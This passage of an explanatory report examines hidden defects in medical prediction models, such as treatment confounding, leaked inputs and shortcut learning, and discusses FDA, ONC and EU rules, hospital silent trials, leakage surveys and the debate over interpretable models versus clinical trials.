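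A standard statistical search of the training data produced 101 relationships, and 28% of them held. That comparison favours the search, because its shorter list contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first removed every relationship that failed the same test in the training data, 33% of the language model's remaining proposals held, compared with 30% of the search's. Once they had merged duplicates, 19 of the language model's proposals had passed both tests, and the search had also found 16 of those.

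## What regulators and hospitals require before a model is used

The people in those experiments examined a model because researchers asked them to. A company or hospital with a new model may get no such request, so what it checks depends largely on regulators and hospital policies. American and European rules call for a lot of information about data and test scores, but hardly any about the patterns a model has learned.

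### What the FDA asks of AI devices

In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical device, including some software. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what an application should contain if the device uses AI. A company may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

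The draft describes shortcuts plainly. It warns that a model can go wrong if all the diseased patients were imaged with the same instrument, or if melanoma photographs include a ruler. It adds that such a cue is particularly hard to find when the validation data contain it too. Several of the things it asks companies to report could have exposed defects like those in the earlier cases:

| What the company should report | Defect it could expose |
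|---|---|
| Names of the clinical sites and dates of collection | Stroke and diabetes files that nobody can trace |
| How developers treated missing values | An average oxygen ratio filled in for 60% of patients |
| How they established the right answer for each patient | Sepsis defined by billing codes |
| The model's inputs | Antibiotics used to predict sepsis |
| Results by site and equipment | An X-ray network that recognises the hospital |

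Someone still has to see the problem in the answer, for example by asking when doctors ordered the antibiotics.

The draft says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and developers should have no access to them. It suggests that at least three US sites or health systems in different regions may be appropriate. Results should be broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, among other factors. A company doesn't need enough patients in each subgroup for a statistically reliable result unless it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A weakness like the hip detector's trouble with abnormal bones could therefore show up in only a handful of images, or go unnoticed.

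The draft's list of subgroups does not include treatment, although the draft tells companies to add any other relevant confounding factors. A company that had never thought of chest drains could cover every subgroup on the list without comparing patients who had drains with those who did not.

The draft covers the effect of medical practice on data, but mainly for data from abroad, where the standard of care may differ. The pneumonia records came from 78 American hospitals, and American care made asthma look safe. Data from three more American sites would probably have shown the same pattern.

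The FDA also wants a description of the model's inputs, structure and training that is detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. The sections on data, model description and validation are mostly about how well the model performs, and on which patients. They do not recommend that a clinician look at how each input affects the prediction. For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a study comparing doctors' performance with and without the device, which at least tests whether the advice helps.

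The FDA has not finished the guidance. It put a final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. In mid-July, it still labelled the document a draft that was not for implementation. AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Software outside device review

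Some clinical software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it revised on 6 January. Software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, a condition that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out in full.
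- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition.

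Under the first condition, X-ray, skin and hip fracture models remain subject to device review, but a model that uses only age, diagnoses and laboratory results may be exempt.

Of these American rules, the fourth condition comes closest to requiring someone to examine a model's reasoning. But that person is a clinician with a patient to treat, who sees the basis for one recommendation at a time. Heat maps did little to help clinicians in that position when the model's advice was biased. A reviewer with access to the whole model and a few hours to study it has a much better chance of finding the bias.

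Under this condition, a glass-box pneumonia model might avoid FDA review more easily than a neural network trained on the same records, because a doctor can follow its calculation. But the glass-box model would still rate asthma as protective unless someone had read its graph and edited it before the hospital started using the model.

Under the 2026 revision, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that does count as a device. This includes certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), and certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. On the same day, the agency withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

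### A disclosure rule that may disappear

A second federal rule requires makers of electronic health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was made if they supply it as part of federally certified software. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* says these disclosures, often called model cards, are meant to show health care organisations how developers built, trained and validated a tool. The Biden administration introduced the requirement in 2023, and it took effect at the start of 2025.

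Model cards can help readers find defects without running the model. A hospital could learn that a sepsis label came from billing codes, or that a score for patients' needs actually predicts cost. The rule makes this information available, but a model card describes how a model was built and how well it performed, so it won't show, for example, that predicted risk falls when creatinine passes 3.5.

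ASTP/ONC, the federal office that wrote the model card requirements, now proposes to remove them entirely. The change is part of its proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), which would delete 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The rule would also remove related risk-management duties, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

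The first reason is partly fair. Nobody seems to have shown that model cards prevent harm, and specialists who knew that the care-management score predicted cost didn't object. But removing the cards would make such defects harder to find for the few people who look for them. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the existing duties still apply.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them. Manufacturers had questioned whether both laws should apply, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that they do.

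The Act's article on data governance requires training and test data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must record where the data came from and why the data were originally collected. They must also check for gaps and for biases that could affect people's health.

These duties require more than a test score. The requirement on data origin alone would rule out the Kaggle stroke file. A conscientious developer of the pneumonia model would have to note that the records contained no patients treated at home, but another developer could simply describe them as representative. The article covers the data and does not require anyone to inspect the patterns a model learned from them.

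The article on human oversight applies once the system is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. To explain those limits, a developer may well need to study what the model has learned, but the article doesn't require an inspection before release.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties:

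| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, places medical devices in the second group. The stand-alone list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some hospital tools could face the earlier date. Freshfields explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance would not be ready in time. Until 2028, AI devices remain subject to the EU's ordinary device law.

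Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This may help auditors, who need such data to test for unequal performance. The hip fracture auditors lacked data on race.

### Voluntary standards and advice

Voluntary standards cover other parts of the work. STANDING Together is a set of recommendations that covers only the data. It describes how to document health datasets, including who is in them, who is missing and how the data was collected. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist that the two Kaggle files failed, calls for enough detail to let others use the model. A paper on a logistic regression should therefore show the model's weights, but the checklist doesn't require anyone to judge them.

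PROBAST+AI is a tool for appraising published models. Its questions cover the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. One question checks for leakage by asking whether the inputs would be available when someone uses the model. A careful appraiser could use it to catch a diagnosis code from the same hospital stay as the prediction, without looking at what the model had learned.

Some published guidance recommends inspecting the model itself, but it is not binding. Liu, Estiri and colleagues (2022) say in *Artificial Intelligence Model Development and Validation*, published in a National Academy of Medicine book, that a black-box model may be good enough if people can trust its output and the treatment it triggers is known to work. Because testing that on new patients is costly, they call it "imperative" to vet a model in advance as thoroughly as possible, for example by inspecting the relationships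 it has learned. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) recommend repeated expert review, along with saliency maps and tests on altered inputs, to catch models that imitate doctors' habits.

### What hospitals do

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of information technology, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and most of those had models from their record software vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without a local accuracy test. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models.

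A yes in the survey doesn't show how thorough the evaluation was. Calculating one AUROC on last year's patients would presumably count as an evaluation, but it can miss nearly every defect described so far.

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model before letting doctors use it. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. During the trial, the hospital checked the model's predictions for new patients but did not show those predictions to clinicians.

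The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the silent trial. The team compared the old and new patients and found differences in age, in which kidney was obstructed, and in image format. After the team corrected for these, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The team also asked clinicians and patients' families what they thought of the tool, and found that the families knew little about how the hospital would use it.

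The silent trial showed that something was wrong, but people had to find the cause. If the image format had stayed the same, the score might not have dropped, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

The FDA has shown some interest in silent trials. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a nonbinding discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper lists shadow deployment, another name for a silent trial, among the possible kinds of evidence that a device works in practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

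Silent trials readily expose some kinds of leakage. A billing code for brain death doesn't exist while the patient is being treated, so a model that depends on it immediately loses accuracy. Silent trials can miss leakage from antibiotic orders because those orders are already in the live record. The first Epic sepsis model could therefore have passed a silent trial unless the testers counted only predictions made before treatment.

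A silent trial, in which doctors can't see the model's predictions, does not reveal treatment confounding. In a silent trial of the pneumonia model, doctors would go on sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and few of them would die, as the model predicts. The hospital's own results would then appear to show that asthma patients are safe to send home, when intensive care was the reason so few died.

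## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every check, including silent trials, misses some defects. The table shows which checks would reveal each defect. Nobody has run every check on every model, so some of the answers about other hospitals are inferred from how the defect arose.

| Model and defect | Would a held-out test show it? | Would another hospital's data show it? | What exposed it | Who recognised it | Possible repair |
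|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: treatment makes asthma look protective | No | No, if that hospital also treats asthma patients intensively | Reading a learned rule | Doctors | Edit the asthma term, though the correct size is unknown |
| Intensive care: risk falls at high creatinine | No | Unlikely | Reading risk curves | Researchers who compared the curves with treatments | Uncertain, because treatment may explain only part of the fall |
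| Intensive care: average oxygen ratio filled in for unmeasured patients | No | Only if testing habits or the handling of gaps differ | Reading a risk curve | Researchers who knew the filled-in value | Retrain with a separate code for missing values |
| First Epic sepsis model: treatment orders among the inputs | No | Only if testers ignore predictions made after treatment began | Comparing the times of predictions and orders | Researchers at a hospital that used the model | Rebuild the model and its label |
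| Care-management score: cost in place of need | No | No | Comparing scores with measures of health | Researchers who knew about unequal spending | Retrain on a better label |
| Stroke and diabetes: data of unknown origin | No | Probably, if the patients are real | Looking for the source | A doctoral student | None |
| Chest X-rays: the network recognises the hospital | No, if the test pools the same hospitals | Yes | Testing at a third hospital system | Researchers | Balance disease rates between hospitals |
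| Chest X-rays: the network relies on chest drains | No | No, because other hospitals use drains too | Looking through the images | A radiologist | New labels and more untreated patients |
| COVID-19: the network recognises the image source | No | Partly | Outside tests and altered images | Computer scientists | Collect better data |
| Skin cancer: skin colour balance and hair affect the score | No | Perhaps | Altered images | Dermatologists | Not tried |
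| Hip fracture: errors on abnormal bones | Only if someone groups patients by bone disease | Only with the same grouping | Reviewing ten errors | A radiologist | Exclude those patients |
| Readmission: a clotting test changed | Only with patients from after the change | Probably | Reading 85 curves | Physicians who knew the hospital's procedures | Remove the curves |

### Which check finds which defect

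Testing a model on data from another hospital exposes a pattern that exists only locally. The X-ray networks had learned to recognise images from Mount Sinai, which did not help them on images from Indiana. But such a test can miss a shortcut that is available at most hospitals, such as chest drains visible in the images.

Sometimes a change within one hospital tests a model much as data from another hospital would. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, describe a model for predicting death in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched to data software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. They also describe a cardiovascular risk model whose predictions drifted away from the observed rates, probably because more people were taking statins. Comparing two hospitals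 where statin use was growing at the same pace would not have revealed this drift, because it would have occurred at both.

People found the asthma and creatinine patterns by reading a rule or a curve that contradicted medical knowledge.

Leaked answers and wrong targets often agree with medical knowledge, so a reviewer has to read the definitions of the inputs and the label. For example, many of the models reviewed in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* used kidney test results to predict kidney disease, although doctors define the disease by some of those results.

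Only a search for their source revealed the problems in the stroke and diabetes files, and that search required no medical training. Recognizing the problem in the clotting curves required knowledge of one hospital's laboratory. A review team therefore needs someone who knows how the data were produced as well as someone who knows the disease.

The held-out column has almost no plain yeses, partly because of how cases become known. If a defect lowers the score on held-out patients, the developers usually notice and fix it, and nobody writes a paper about it.

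### How often models have defects

Researchers have tried to measure how common problems are by grading many published models at once. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, looked for models that use chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 415 relevant papers, screened them for relevance and documentation, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. (The journal version has 62 papers and the same conclusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.)

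Roberts and colleagues graded the papers with PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, and found a high risk of bias in 54 of the 61. Some papers used children as the comparison group. Children were far less likely to get COVID-19, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Only 13 papers reported an external test, and in one the "external" dataset already contained the images used for training. Roberts and colleagues could not judge the inputs in 38 papers because a network had extracted its own features from the images.

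Newer reviews that use PROBAST report very different rates of high risk of bias. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models to predict height* covers models of height or weight in fetal and child medicine, and rates all 180 newly developed models as high risk. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* gives that rating to only 12 of 26 studies. Excluding those 12 lowered the median AUROC only slightly, from 0.820 to 0.800.

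A high risk of bias means that the way researchers chose patients or tested a model could have made its results misleading, not that anyone found a defect in the model. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* uses a version of the tool that rates a study as high risk on one item solely for lacking an external test. A reviewer could give the 2015 pneumonia model that rating without discovering its problem with asthma.

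Surveys of leakage come closer to counting actual faults. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers from 17 fields that had documented leakage, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. The list records leakage in 16 of the 62 COVID-19 papers, far fewer than the number with a high risk of bias, and in 39 of the 50 papers in another radiology review.

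Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly and list eight types. These include testing a model on its own training data, putting the same patient in both the training and test sets, and choosing test patients who do not represent the people the model is for. Only one of the eight types involves an input the model should not have had, such as a blood pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan say that recognising this type requires knowledge of the subject, so they suggest that researchers justify each input.

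The other types can greatly inflate a score. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reviewed 119 evaluations of models that detect schizophrenia from the brain's electrical activity. It found leakage in 74, no leakage in 25, and too little detail to tell in the other 20. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

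Those evaluations differed in other ways too, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites a better comparison, on a single set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when researchers divided the scans slice by slice, which let images of one patient into both the training and test sets. It fell to 66% when they kept all of a patient's images in the same set. Only 2 of the 44 studies the paper reviewed met all three of its standards for a credible result.

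*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, a much more favourable result. It based these ratings on the studies' reported methods. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that such ratings can miss errors in the code, so they call their own total a lower bound.

A hospital can discover many of these testing errors by trying the model on its own patients, because a model that only memorised old patients does badly on new ones. The surveys are therefore of little use for estimating how common the harder-to-detect defects are. Ramadan and colleagues' figure of 40.2% for diagnosis codes from the same stay is an exception. No comparable figure seems to exist for treatment confounding.

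### Why published cases do not give a rate

Suppose hospitals use 1,000 models. Researchers examine 50 of them, find serious defects in 20 and publish 20 papers. Someone who reads only those papers sees a defect in every model. Even if the researchers missed nothing in the models they examined, the papers are consistent with a defect rate across all 1,000 models of anywhere from 2%, if the 950 unexamined models are all sound, to 97%, if they are all faulty.

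Researchers also study the models they can get rather than a random sample, such as a sepsis model their own hospital uses or a skin cancer app anyone can download. They may choose a model because something already seems wrong, as when nurses complain about alerts. Treatment confounding turns up mostly in glass-box models, probably because people can see it there rather than because these models are especially prone to it.

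Even the surveys have a selection problem. Kapoor and Narayanan report leakage in all 22 papers they collected, but they had searched for papers that documented failures, so a review that found no errors in its field would have been left out. Roberts and colleagues avoided this by searching for all COVID-19 imaging models, whatever their quality. But their result comes from research papers written in a hurry in 2020, and few of those models reached a hospital.

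Caruana's claim that every medical model has learned half a dozen wrong things fits the pneumonia model, the one he knows best. In slides from 2022, he warns about six patterns in that model, including the asthma rule and jumps at round-number ages. But this is only one model, and one of the six patterns, lower risk with chest pain, may be real.

People who read the curves of the pneumonia, intensive-care, sepsis and readmission models found something questionable in each one. A hospital that inspects a model trained on its own records should probably expect the same. The published cases don't show that this is true of every model, because nobody has inspected a random sample of the models in use.

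### Readable models or rigorous tests

Experts disagree about what a hospital should require before it trusts a model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models people can interpret. Grote (2023) gives two of her reasons in *The Allure of Simplicity*. The first is that post hoc explanations often misrepresent the network they are supposed to explain. The second is that developers who choose suitable inputs and collect better data can often make an interpretable model about as accurate as a black box.

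The evidence from tables of patient data supports her on accuracy. Glass-box models did about as well as black boxes on both the pneumonia and the heart-attack data. Researchers also found the asthma rule, the creatinine curve and the clotting curves by reading the models.

Readable models are harder to use for images. Grote notes that the programs that first matched specialists at reading medical images were all deep neural networks, and he doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace them. He hopes instead for networks with some readable parts. His main example, which Rudin helped develop, assesses breast lesions on mammograms by comparing them with typical lesions it has learned. Radiologists marked the lesions' edges on some of the training images, and training penalises the network for relying on anything irrelevant.

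That network's AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote says it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared. The design should discourage reliance on a hospital marker in the corner of the image, but it might not prevent reliance on a misleading cue inside the lesion, like the size of the optic disc in the glaucoma experiment.

The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and in his view a medical model does not need to be understandable either. It should, however, have to be shown to help patients, preferably in a randomised trial. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his warning that without evidence of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Baydili and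 colleagues also want proof of better outcomes, and list independent, prospective testing among the steps towards clinical use.

The hip fracture detector and the first Epic sepsis model support London's position, because only tests on patients could show how many fractures the detector would miss at Stanford, or how little the sepsis model could predict before treatment began.

Grote replies that trial results are less likely to hold in a new setting for models than for drugs. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the patients or cameras differ. He mentions an eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. A trial also measures an average effect, which may hide harm to a small group.

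The invented asthma example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a trial gives the pneumonia model to doctors treating 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have asthma, and compares them with 1,000 patients whose doctors don't have it. The doctors with the model follow its advice and send the 50 home, where about 10 die instead of the two or three who would have died in intensive care. Around 100 deaths would be expected in each group, and the totals could easily differ by a dozen by chance. The extra deaths would therefore probably go unnoticed unless someone counted the patients with asthma separately, but a doctor who read the rule before the trial could prevent them.

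Hatherley and colleagues give a different reply to London. They argue that accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond sensibly to the predictions, and that doctors may ignore a black box, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could do more good. They cite interviews in which some medical users wanted a program only to point out suspicious regions on an image, and said it did not have to be very accurate. Their argument is reasonable as a point about whether doctors will use a model but weaker as one about safety, because the danger in the experiment with biased advice was that clinicians followed bad predictions.

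Marzyeh Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner (the radiologist behind the hip fracture audit) and Andrew Beam also put rigorous testing first. They doubt that current explanation methods can show a doctor whether to trust a prediction for one patient. The planted hospital tag and the heat-map experiment support this doubt. But their objection is mainly to explanations added to a black box, and it is weaker for a glass-box model, where the curves are the actual calculation.

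Grote ultimately favors readable models, including networks with readable parts. This is partly because he expects them to perform more consistently across hospitals, though he says this needs more research. But the asthma rule could be just as consistent across hospitals and still be dangerous.

Making the care-management score readable would not have been enough to expose its defect either. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) uses both that score and the asthma rule to argue that a transparent model gives people a chance to detect bias. The asthma rule supports this argument. But a readable version of the care-management score would have shown that expensive illnesses raise next year's costs, which is true. The defect was the choice of cost as the target, and a readable or accurate model would have reproduced it.
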